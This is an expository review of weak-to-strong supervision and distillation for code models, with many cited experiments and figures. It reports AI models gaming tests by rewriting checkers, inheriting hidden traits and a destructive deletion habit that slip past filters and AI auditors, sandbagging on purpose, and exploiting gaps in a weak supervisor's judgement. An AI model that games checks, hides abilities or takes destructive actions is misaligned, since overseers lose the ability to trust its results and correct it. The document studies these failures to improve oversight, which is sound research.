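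### On-Policy Reverse Distillation

On-Policy Reverse Distillation, from September 2026, also uses the change in a weak teacher, but it lets the tests decide whether to follow it. At each step of training:

1. The student writes eight programs for a problem, and the tests mark each as a pass or a failure. As in GRPO, this produces an update g for every token, which is a list of how much to raise or lower the score of each possible next token.
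2. The teacher and its earlier, untrained version both read the student's text. The difference between their next-token scores, rescaled to length 1, is the direction d in which training changed the teacher at that point.
3. The method strengthens the part of g that lies along d and leaves the rest alone.

The formula for the new update is

g′ = g + λ(d·g)d

Here d·g is the amount of g that lies along d, and λ sets the strength, which is 0.5 for code. Real updates involve many tokens, but two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Let g = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8). Then d·g = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and

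g′ = (2, 1) + 0.5 × 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 1.8)

The part along d has grown from 2 to 3, and the part at right angles to it, (0.8, −0.6), is unchanged.

If the tests push the student the opposite way, with g = (−2, −1), then d·g is −2 and g′ = (−2.6, −1.8). The method then pushes the student away from what the teacher learned, and more strongly than the tests alone would. If g is zero, so is g′. The teacher can therefore only amplify an update that the tests produce, and the student is never trained to match the teacher.

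Opposing the teacher is risky early in training, because a program that passes may still contain poor choices that happened to do no harm. For code, the method therefore increases λ for opposing updates from zero to its full value over the first 45 updates. Both kinds of amplification mattered in trials on mathematics and logic puzzles. A version that amplified only agreement improved quickly, then declined as its answers grew towards the length limit. When only opposition was amplified, performance fell to near zero.

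### Did the larger coder overtake its teacher?

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* includes a programming experiment in which the teacher was Qwen3-8B-Base after 435 updates of reinforcement learning with tests. The student, Qwen3-14B-Base, received 150 updates. The table shows pass@1 in per cent, and "APPS" refers to the competition-level problems in that benchmark.

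| Model or training method | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval+ | CodeContests | APPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B teacher | 28.67 | 83.74 | 18.16 | 22.01 | 38.15 |
| 14B student, untrained | 22.04 | 69.02 | 8.73 | 11.04 | 27.71 |
| Tests alone (GRPO) | 29.03 | 83.44 | 12.64 | 17.93 | 35.76 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 29.84 | 86.29 | 16.79 | 20.92 | 38.46 |
| Tests plus a separate distillation objective | 29.96 | 83.53 | 13.68 | 18.17 | 36.33 |
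| On-Policy Reverse Distillation | 31.61 | 86.63 | 18.11 | 24.16 | 40.13 |

The student scored higher than its teacher on average and on three of the four benchmarks. On CodeContests it scored 18.11 against the teacher's 18.16. The trained students' scores are averages over five checkpoints between updates 30 and 150, while the teacher's score comes from a single finished model. The averages therefore reflect how fast the students learned as well as how good they became, and probably understate their performance at the end of training.

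The teacher is weak only in that it is smaller than the student. It began more than ten points ahead of the untrained student, so the supervision was strong-to-weak at first and became weak-to-strong only when the student overtook the teacher. Feng and colleagues' mathematics results include better examples of a teacher that is worse at the task from the start.

The margins for code are also small. The new method beat ordinary distillation by 1.67 points on average, and each method was trained only once. On four kinds of logic puzzle, it beat the best alternative by 10.80 points, so the evidence that the method works is stronger than the evidence that it helps with programming.

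The comparison with tests alone leaves out the computation used to train the teacher. The paper counts only the student's updates, but the teacher had already had 435 of its own. The researchers have in mind a developer who already has a trained small model. A developer who had to train the teacher first might do better to use that computation on the student. During the student's training, the method takes only about 12% more time per run and 10% more memory than GRPO.

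### When the teacher's direction fails

Because the method can only amplify an existing update, it does nothing when all eight attempts fail. The researchers saw this on logic puzzles when they reversed the sizes, using an 8B teacher and a 1.7B student. Most of the student's answers were invalid, so the answer checker seldom gave the attempts different scores. On-Policy Reverse Distillation stayed below 20%, while ordinary distillation, which doesn't need a successful attempt, reached 40.5%. The same problem could arise for a strong coder on very hard tasks. The researchers suggest starting with a short period of copying or ordinary distillation.

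The direction d can also include changes unrelated to solving the task. On a puzzle about rotating a coloured cube, the teacher's answers had become much shorter during its training. The student learned to shorten its answers too, improved quickly and then stalled at 52.5%. Once the researchers noticed the problem, they fixed it easily by measuring the teacher's change from update 30, after most of the shortening, and the student reached 89.5%.

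The teacher doesn't have to be very good. In another logic puzzle, a teacher that solved only 29.0% of the problems helped a student reach about 88%. The teacher's influence faded during training because the student's updates lined up less and less with the teacher's direction. By the end, the student's writing style in mathematics was closer to that of a model trained on answer checks alone than to the teacher's.

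### Rival uses of a weak model

The same paper compares several ways to use a 4B teacher with an 8B student. The scores below are averages over AIME 2024 and two kinds of logic puzzle. The teacher scored 44.0% and the untrained student 13.2%.

| How the student learns | Answer checks while the student trains? | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no teacher | Yes | 45.4% |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | No | 45.7% |
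| Copying the teacher's correct solutions | Yes, to select them | 48.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with the teacher's attempts mixed in | Yes | 54.2% |
| Direct On-Policy Distillation | No | 37.8% |
| Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation | No | 49.2% |
| On-Policy Reverse Distillation | Yes | 60.8% |

The two methods that use only the teacher's change had less information than On-Policy Reverse Distillation, which also used a verdict on every attempt. Both methods are sensitive to how strongly they apply the change, and the researchers used the settings from the original papers instead of tuning them for these models. That may partly explain why Direct On-Policy Distillation did so much worse here than in Feng and colleagues' own experiments. None of these comparisons involved code.

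A weak model's mistakes can be useful too. *Weak-Driven Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) mixes the student's next-token scores with those of an earlier, weaker version of the same model, then trains the mixture to predict the correct token. Training pushes down a wrong token's score in proportion to the probability the mixture gives that token. Suppose the student gives a wrong token a probability of 0.01, but the weaker version gives it a much higher one, so the mixture gives it 0.1. Training then pushes against that token ten times as hard. In models with 3B to 8B parameters, this raised average code scores by up to 4.4 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The method needs correct solutions to train on, so the weak model only affects which mistakes are corrected most strongly.

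### Where the improvement came from

Anthropic's experiment and the reverse-distillation experiment both used a smaller model to help a larger one with code, but they drew on different sources of information.

| | Weak labels only | Weak teacher plus tests |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Judging whether a program is correct | Writing programs |
| What the weak model supplied | Labels, some of them wrong | The direction in which tests had improved it |
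| What the student's prior ability supplied | Grounds for doubting some labels | Some programs that pass |
| Where correct answers came in | Training the supervisor and scoring the methods | Training both the teacher and the student |
| Result for code | PGR of 0.47 | 40.13%, against 38.15% for the teacher |

In the programming experiment, tests alone raised the student's average by 8.05 points, and the small teacher's direction added another 4.37. But that direction came from 435 updates of training with tests, so it reused earlier test results. The gain therefore does not show that a weak model's own judgement can replace tests. We also can't calculate a PGR to compare with Anthropic's 0.47, because the experiment had no strong ceiling, such as a student trained on tests until it stopped improving.

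Anthropic's student model had no tests to learn from, so that experiment is the better guide to supervision when nobody can check the answers. The result depended on what the student had already learned. The best method worked less well on code than on maths, and the method that relied most on the student's predictions before training failed. A stronger student might make better predictions about code and so make better use of weak labels, but in the one trial with a much larger model, on chat preferences, the model's initial predictions gave too weak a signal to help.

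## What else does a student inherit, and what do tests miss?

Nearly all the programming results so far are pass rates. They measure capability, which is whether a model can write a program that works on the tested inputs. Reliability also requires that the program do what the user wanted, safely, even when nobody checks. A coding agent could fix the bug in an issue and pass the issue's tests while also giving every user of the machine access to a private file.

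Researchers mostly measure capability because it is easy to test. A test suite runs in seconds, but to study reliability, researchers have to decide in advance which unwanted behaviour to look for, then create situations in which it might appear. A student could match its teacher's pass rate and still have picked up unwanted behaviours.

### Patches that pass but should not be merged

Tests are a lenient measure even of finished work. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, checked this on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed patches by five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing who had written each one. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the tests.

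Reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The reviewers accepted 68% of these, and METR counted that rate as a perfect score. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

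Some rejections concerned only style, such as wordy code that ignored the project's conventions. Others were for patches that broke something else or did not resolve the issue, and the tests should have caught these failures. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor could have revised the patch, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what the models could achieve.

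Tests can also reject correct patches, but this was rare in METR's sample, where the maintainers would have accepted a patch that failed the tests for only 1 of 27 issues. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* attributes such faults to tests that a project's developers wrote to check one particular change. OpenAI's audit found far more faulty tests, but it examined problems that a strong model kept failing.

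### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from text that has no apparent connection to it. A reviewer who can see a bad patch would find no visible sign of such a trait in the training data.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). They told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loved cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any response that was in the wrong format or hinted at cats, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this student named the cat 67.7% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the original model.

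The effect also works through code. When the teacher answered programming prompts, the student still came to prefer cats, even though the researchers had removed every response containing the word "cat" and used another model to look for subtler references.

Blank and colleagues traced the effect to the model's activations, the internal values it computes for each token. They averaged the activations with and without the instruction to love cats and subtracted one average from the other to get a vector. Adding this vector to an ordinary copy of the model has much the same effect as the instruction. It makes the model favour cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that starts as the same model can best imitate those numbers by learning a similar shift in its activations, so it also acquires the preference. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while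 it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

Running the teacher's programs against tests would not prevent this, because tests remove only incorrect programs and the programs that carry the trait may all be correct. The signal need not be in any single example. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a biased teacher used each number, then drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies. Students trained on these still acquired 40–92% of the usual effect in one family of small models and 5–36% in another. Earlier work on chat models found that similar scrambling largely removed the effect, so the importance of these frequencies varies. In code, the signal might be how often a teacher chooses one of several equivalent constructions, all of which pass the tests.

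### How closely related must the models be?

The effect is much stronger when teacher and student start from the same model. Blank and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes on the 7B teacher's numbers, and their preference for cats changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 points. Tang and colleagues varied the relationship more finely and compared each student with controls that had learned from unbiased models:

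| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting model is therefore not strictly necessary, but without it the effect is usually slight.

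Others doubt that the effect matters much in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in its training, but 12.9% of the time with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million weights.

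The finding most relevant to current practice is that on-policy distillation can pass on a teacher's preference. Tang and colleagues had students continue ordinary web text while a biased teacher supplied its token probabilities. The students picked up the preference with less training than they needed through numbers, even though there was no teacher-written text to filter. Ignoring the probabilities of 43 animal-name tokens weakened the effect but did not remove it. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that a hidden habit of refusing requests passed weakly through a teacher's text and much more strongly through its probabilities.

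Two conditions favour inheritance: the teacher shares the student's base model, and it exposes its probabilities. Developers who merge specialists into one model, as DeepSeek does, often meet both. Those who distil a large model into a small one usually have the probabilities but not the shared base model. None of these experiments approached the scale of a released model, so they suggest where to look for a problem but don't show that one exists.

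Skills can pass the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated instructions. A student from the same base model trained on those answers reached up to 59.8% accuracy at counting letters, while one trained on answers from an ordinary copy of the model stayed at 26.6%. A student from a different base model gained nothing. Some of what a student gains by copying a related teacher may therefore have little to do with the content of the solutions.

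### An agent that learned to delete

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a habit that could do more damage than a preference for cats, namely deleting things. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response. This teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks such as reading files and producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, including mild words such as "clean", and trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest.

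The test tasks let the agent choose what to do, such as whether to delete or archive a suspicious file. In a second version, the agent could investigate first, and its actions took effect.

| Model | Chose a destructive action first (plan only) | Destroyed something (actions carried out) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher that preferred reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
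| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The middle row shows that learning from short, decisive plans accounts for only a small part of the rise. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the 35.5% is an average of three training runs that gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. An AI auditor that read the filtered plans removed 1 of 1,200, and students trained on the remaining plans were no safer.

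The filter itself may have carried some of the signal. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the other teachers', which left an unusual mix of tasks. That can't be the whole explanation, because the habit also passed between larger models, whose plans mostly survived the filter.

Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the habit. The student scored within three points of the original model on general knowledge and school mathematics, and it obeyed explicit instructions not to delete things in nearly every case. The habit appeared when the instructions left room for judgement, which is also when a user depends on the agent's reliability.

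### Copying a teacher that cheats

A teacher's habit of gaming tests is a more direct threat to code training, because tests usually decide which solutions to keep. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this with a number puzzle. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, the model should answer 3 × 5 + 7. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file checks it. The model can edit both, so it can also change the target or rewrite the check to accept any answer.

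The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, made about 16,000 attempts and sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. The researchers applied the usual filter and kept the 15,599 attempts that passed the check. This removed honest failures but kept every successful cheat, so about 1.2% of the remaining attempts, or fewer than 200, were cheats.

After copying these attempts, the students still almost never cheated. Cheating appeared in the next stage, reinforcement learning with the same check as the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat when it went straight to reinforcement learning, but when it copied the teacher first, it ended up cheating on 96.3% of problems, almost always by rewriting the check. Results varied a good deal between models. Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated even after both copying and reinforcement learning, while two of the eight models learned to cheat without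 any teacher.

The habit spread to other tasks. On HumanEval problems with a few visible tests, an AI judge looked for cheats in programs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, such as returning the expected outputs without computing them. Among the programs that passed the visible tests, the judge flagged 3% before any of this training and 38% after it.

Better filtering worked here. When the researchers removed the cheats before the student copied anything, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the student solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried. But they could identify the cheats only because arithmetic gives an exact answer that doesn't depend on the editable check. For a repository issue, the tests are often the only check. An easier defence is to penalise any attempt that alters the test files. A file comparison can detect those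 changes, but it would miss subtler cheats.

A student may learn to cheat even from training data with every cheat removed. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout had GPT-4o-mini solve programming problems under a prompt that encouraged gaming the tests. They kept only honest solutions, 146 in all, and trained models on them without the prompt. GPT-4o then cheated more than before. GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less than before but more than it did after ordinary training.

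The likely cause is the reasoning that came with the solutions. Half of the reasoning traces mention a test case and about a third state an intention to pass the tests, so the student practises thinking about the tests even though every program is honest. The effect also appeared in models other than the one that wrote the solutions, which is further evidence suggesting the visible reasoning matters. Training on the programs alone would help test this explanation.

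### Insecure code

Whether insecure coding passes from teacher to student is much less clear, but there is good reason to suspect it does. A program that pastes a user's name into a database query works for every ordinary name in its tests, yet an attacker can enter a command instead. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable. If a student learns from programs like these, many of its training examples will be insecure yet pass their tests.

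Few studies have directly measured what the student then does. Dang and colleagues came close with a teacher that habitually used `chmod 777`, a command that lets every user read, change and run a file. They replaced each such command in the training data with a safer one. The student still used the unsafe setting first in 2 of the 26 tasks where it changed permissions, while the original model never did. Two cases from a single test run could easily be due to chance.

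The indirect evidence on whether students inherit a teacher's security flaws is mixed. *SoK* (2025) found that models shown one insecure example in a prompt did not generally reproduce its flaws, but reading one example is a much weaker influence than training on thousands. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) found that a bias planted by an attacker appeared in 69.4% of a teacher's responses and 76.9% of its student's, though a deliberate bias may spread more readily than accidental flaws. A straightforward experiment would be to scan a student's programs for vulnerabilities before and after it trains on a teacher's programs, and again after it trains only on those that pass a security check.

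### When coder and reviewer have the same blind spots

A reviewing model could catch some of what tests miss if it doesn't fail on the same problems as the coder. Suppose a coder makes an error on 10% of tasks and a reviewer misses 20% of errors. If the reviewer is no more likely to miss this coder's errors than any others, 2% of tasks (0.10 × 0.20) end up with an undetected error. If it misses 70% of this coder's errors, the figure is 7%. A second reviewer that independently misses 20% of errors would cut the 2% to 0.4%, but one with the same blind spots as the first would leave the 7% almost unchanged.

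Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of such overlap called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were unrelated. Suppose two models judge whether programs are correct, and each is right 90% of the time. By chance, both would be right on 81% of programs and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they agree on 95% instead, κ is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.72, and both are wrong on 7.5% of programs rather than 1%. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and, on questions with several options, counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

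Nine models judged 39 models' answers to exam questions without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models more similar to it, as measured by κ, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

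Similarity also limits what a student can gain from a weak supervisor. Goel and colleagues repeated Burns and colleagues' experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the supervisors' 79.2%. Students gained most where their initial errors were least like their supervisors'. The correlation between similarity (κ) and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student.

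Weak labels may teach the student something new as well as drawing out what it already knows. The weakly supervised student correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that its supervisor got right but a copy of the student trained on correct labels got wrong. Part of that may be ordinary variation between training runs.

Across 130 models, the more accurate ones shared more errors with similarly accurate models from other developers. Choosing a reviewer from a different company may therefore give less protection as models improve. All of this evidence comes from language tasks and exam questions, mostly multiple-choice. There is a hint of the same pattern in code, because the nine models in the analysis of C programs made broadly the same mistakes.

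A reviewer's overall detection rate doesn't show whether the 2% case or the 7% case applies. Finding out requires collecting a sample of the coder's own errors by other means, such as user reports or expert review, and counting how many the reviewer misses.

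## Does success with a strong teacher show that weak supervisors can work?

Experiments in which one model improves another's code are easy to read as good news about human oversight of AI. The argument would go like this:

1. One model's feedback reliably improves another model's code.
2. People will supervise models more capable than themselves with similar feedback.
3. Therefore, human supervision of those models will work.

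The claim about models is roughly true when the teacher is much stronger than the student, though "reliably" overstates it. GPT-4o-mini's critiques helped less than a bare message that the code was wrong, and copying a stronger model's unfiltered attempts made a 9B coding agent worse. Many of the successes also relied on tests to select the teacher's solutions or reward the critic's advice.

The word "similar" makes the claim about people wrong. A person can write advice in the same form as Claude Opus 4.6's, a sentence or two every few steps, but Opus was a far better programmer than the agents it advised. A student can gain by copying a strong teacher's answers, but a weak supervisor has no answers that the student lacks, so its feedback has to draw out an ability the student already has. Burns and colleagues think this is possible in principle, because a model that can write complicated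 code should also be able to assess whether the code does what the user asked.

A strong student may also exploit gaps in its supervisor's judgement. Suppose a supervisor approves every correct program and one in ten of the wrong ones. If the student is right half the time, the supervisor approves 55% of its programs, and 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%, of those are wrong. Now suppose training rewards approval, and the student learns which mistakes the supervisor overlooks, until the supervisor approves half of its wrong programs. The student is still right only half the time, but the supervisor now approves 75% of its programs, and a third of those are wrong. A weak student has more trouble finding gaps in a strong teacher's judgement, but it can still stumble on one, as the models that learned to rewrite a puzzle's checker did.

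The claim that weak supervisors can work therefore needs evidence from supervisors who are weaker than their students. It is also hard to test, because nobody will have correct answers to check the student's work against. EleutherAI points out that even if a model happens to generalize as its supervisors hope, they can confirm this only with a signal more reliable than ordinary human judgement.

### What carries over

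The training methods do not depend on who supplies the feedback. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, for instance, a strong model answers a question and a weak critic comments on the answer. The strong model with the comment in its prompt then teaches a student, which is the same model without the comment. The critic doesn't have to know the answer, as long as its comments are useful and don't mislead. The student no longer needs the critic after training.

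A weak supervisor can also use the same critique formats as a strong teacher. It can give advice without code, attach a failing input to each reported bug, or have a second reader check the advice before the coder sees it.

Experiments with strong critics also give a rough measure of how much good feedback could help. With Qwen3-32B, the untrained 4B critic's advice produced about 8% of the gain from Opus's high-level advice, and the trained critic's produced about 31%. A weak critic could still outperform a strong one if it knows something the strong one doesn't. But if a kind of advice fails when Opus gives it, there is little reason to expect it to work from a weaker supervisor.

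### How people differ from small models

Burns and colleagues did test weak supervisors, but they used small models rather than people. They list two reasons the results might be too optimistic.

One difference is that human errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing is good at predicting what people will say. If a reviewer never checks intervals that share an endpoint, the student could learn to predict the reviewer's approval instead of learning whether a program is correct. Predicting approval fits the labels better where the reviewer is wrong and equally well elsewhere. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting a tiny model's mistakes. In Burns and colleagues' early experiments with artificial errors, students generalized better when the errors were harder to imitate.

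The other is that pretraining data already contains human-level answers. A student learning to judge contest programs has probably read many correct solutions and discussions of them. Knowledge that nobody has written down may be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues report one encouraging result from image recognition. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise models pretrained with DINO, which learns from unlabelled images. The students clearly outperformed AlexNet, although they had seen no labels in pretraining.

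A 2025 Alignment Forum post on weak-to-strong generalization argues that a strong enough student should end up imitating its weak supervisor, errors included. It compares the student to a video-game emulator, which needs a much more powerful computer than the old console it reproduces. A somewhat stronger student may be unable to reproduce its supervisor's errors, but a vastly stronger one could, given enough labels. The post also notes that pretraining on text written by weak models makes them easier to imitate, and today's pretraining data probably contains far more of this text than GPT-4's did. If weak-to-strong training works because the student has already seen the desired behaviour, superhuman performance would need a different explanation.

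As a remedy, the post proposes limiting the total influence of the weak labels. For example, the first label could double the odds of a hypothesis, and each later label could have half the effect of the previous one on the logarithm of the odds. Any number of labels could then multiply the odds by at most 2^(1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2², or 4. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments, and its author doesn't expect it to help with superhuman performance.

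So far, Burns and colleagues' larger students have copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. Nobody knows how large the gap between student and supervisor must be before that trend reverses.

### When weak labels work

A student needs enough pretraining before weak labels can help it. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took copies of two 7B-class models saved at 471 points during pretraining and trained them on a 1B model's judgements of which chatbot answers were more helpful or less harmful. The earliest copies, including about the first 15 of the 154 from the Pythia model, failed to beat their supervisor. Later copies succeeded, but their accuracy eventually levelled off.

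The team's theory, which covers a much simpler model, predicts this pattern. If the student starts close enough to the truth, its expected error after t training steps is at most about

rᵗ × starting error + (1 − rᵗ) × floor

where r is slightly below 1. Suppose the starting error is 0.6, the floor is 0.2 and rᵗ has fallen to 0.25. The limit is then 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.30. Further training brings the limit closer to 0.2 but never below it. Part of the floor comes from the supervisor's systematic bias and grows with the square of that bias, so halving the bias cuts that part to a quarter. A student that starts from random weights fails in this theory even with correct labels.

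Yao and colleagues also found a way to predict which copies would succeed. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to identify the right answer from a copy's internal activations. The probe's accuracy was a better guide to the copy's success than how well the copy predicted text.

Burns and colleagues' probes suggest that training on weak labels makes the correct answer easier to read from the student. On a set of language tasks, probes trained on correct labels were right 72% of the time before the student was trained on weak labels and 78% afterwards. Fully training the student on correct labels gave 82%. This fits the elicitation account, which *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops mathematically. A developer could use a probe to check whether a model already separates good programs from bad ones, but would need some correct labels to train the probe.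 Yao and colleagues leave code generation to future work.

Yao and colleagues' simulations also reproduced the decline that Burns and colleagues saw when students trained too long on weak labels. When the task was to predict preferences between chatbot answers, stopping training at the best moment would have added about 5 points to PGR. Burns and colleagues gained 10 to 20 points by first training the student on the text of the answers, without the preferences, to make the task more familiar.

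How much a supervisor's errors matter depends partly on their cause. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that in a simple linear model, a student can compensate for a teacher that has overfitted its training data. Systematic errors are harder to remove. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) tries to clean up a weak model's text by favouring tokens that the weak model's alignment training made more likely. This improved stronger models on two general instruction-following tests, but the main results don't include a separate score for code.

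Discarding wrong labels can also change the mix of tasks. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn that discarding them can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard ones. Their remedy improves both the labels and the questions, and on mathematics it recovered up to the whole gap for some models. A method that works in one subject may still fail in another. The Anthropic agents' second method helped with maths but made judgements of code worse.

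### Putting non-experts in charge

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a more direct test of human supervision, now known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get expert-level work out of the model without expert help, and the experts grade the result. If it falls short, the researchers change the method of supervision and try again. For code, novice programmers could direct an agent to resolve a repository issue, and the project's maintainers could judge the patch.

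In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early version with two hard question-answering tasks, using known answers in place of expert graders. People questioned an unreliable model in conversation before they answered. The researchers report that this simple strategy worked surprisingly well, though imperfectly.

That is encouraging for question answering, but neither task involved writing or reviewing programs. In the nearest coding experiment, OpenAI used unit tests in place of expert graders and found that an early critic's comments did not significantly help contractors choose between two contest solutions.

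### Weak judges and strong arguments

A judge who can't evaluate a program might still be able to evaluate arguments about it. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on nine kinds of question, each with two possible answers. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

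Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but this comparison favours debate because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A more demanding test is whether judges do better with debate than when they answer alone. Most did when the debaters could quote from an article that the judges couldn't see. When judges and debaters had the same information, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and hurt the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

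The coding part was small. The researchers had a model write short Python solutions to grade-school arithmetic problems, then ran them to find one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The judge had to choose between the two, which requires reading a program but is a much smaller task than reviewing a repository.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges were about as easily convinced when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions without an article, the consultant chose correctly 84% of the time. If a judge agrees with it 90% of the time, whether or not it is right, the judge's accuracy is 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1, or 77%, which is lower than the 84% it would get by accepting every answer. That judge catches only a tenth of the consultant's mistakes, and training on its verdicts would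 reward the rest. In the equivalent form of debate, judges caught many more wrong answers but also rejected some right ones.

A person who uses a single coding agent is like a consultancy judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this comparison for AI use in general and cites an earlier study in which many human judges went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

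A judge can still choose the wrong answer when a second model points out the flaw. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge chose wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made its own logical error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly. None of these experiments trained models to win debates, as developers would eventually want to do. The debaters had also been trained to be honest, so they may have been poor at arguing for wrong answers.

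### Recovering an ability that a model hides

If weak supervision works by drawing out an existing ability, a good way to test it is on a model that researchers know has the ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by deliberately hiding an ability. For code, they trained a 7B DeepSeek model to write good programs when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate the poor programs of the much smaller Pythia-1B. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, on problems that GPT-4 could solve.

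The locked model recovered nearly all its ability after training on very few of GPT-4's solutions. When trained on weaker solutions from Llama-7B, it became better than Llama-7B but stayed below its performance with the password, however many examples it was trained on.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding ability when the reward depended on whether each program was correct. It worked less well in mathematics, where Pythia-1B was so poor that the model imitating it seldom produced a good solution to reward. When the researchers used GPT-3.5's ratings of code quality as the reward instead, the model learned a little faster at first, but its programs eventually got worse. The programs that GPT-3.5 rated highest were not always correct.

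When the researchers password-locked one model on both code and mathematics, good demonstrations in one subject restored performance in the other. But a password lock is a simple way to hide an ability. In a toy task, models that had learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to recover, and abilities that models hide for other reasons could be even harder to restore.

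Ryd and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, using a model trained to sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability. The tasks were olympiad mathematics, science questions and contest programming. The AI news site The Decoder reported that the model was gpt-oss-120b and the supervisors were GPT-4o-mini and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

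| Training | Share of the model's normal performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Copying GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Copying Llama-3.1-8B's answers | 40% on mathematics |
| Reinforcement learning alone, with a weak judge | Almost none on mathematics |
| Copying weak answers, then reinforcement learning | 88–99%, even with Llama-3.1-8B |
| The same, when the model can recognise training | 36% on mathematics and 60% on science with Llama-3.1-8B |

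Reinforcement learning alone usually taught the model to write convincing wrong answers. Training it to copy weak answers beforehand stopped the sandbagging, so the model began to try correct answers that the judge could then reward. This is the best evidence here that a weak supervisor can recover a strong model's ability, and the evidence includes programming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* likewise found that training recovered hidden abilities more consistently than prompting did.

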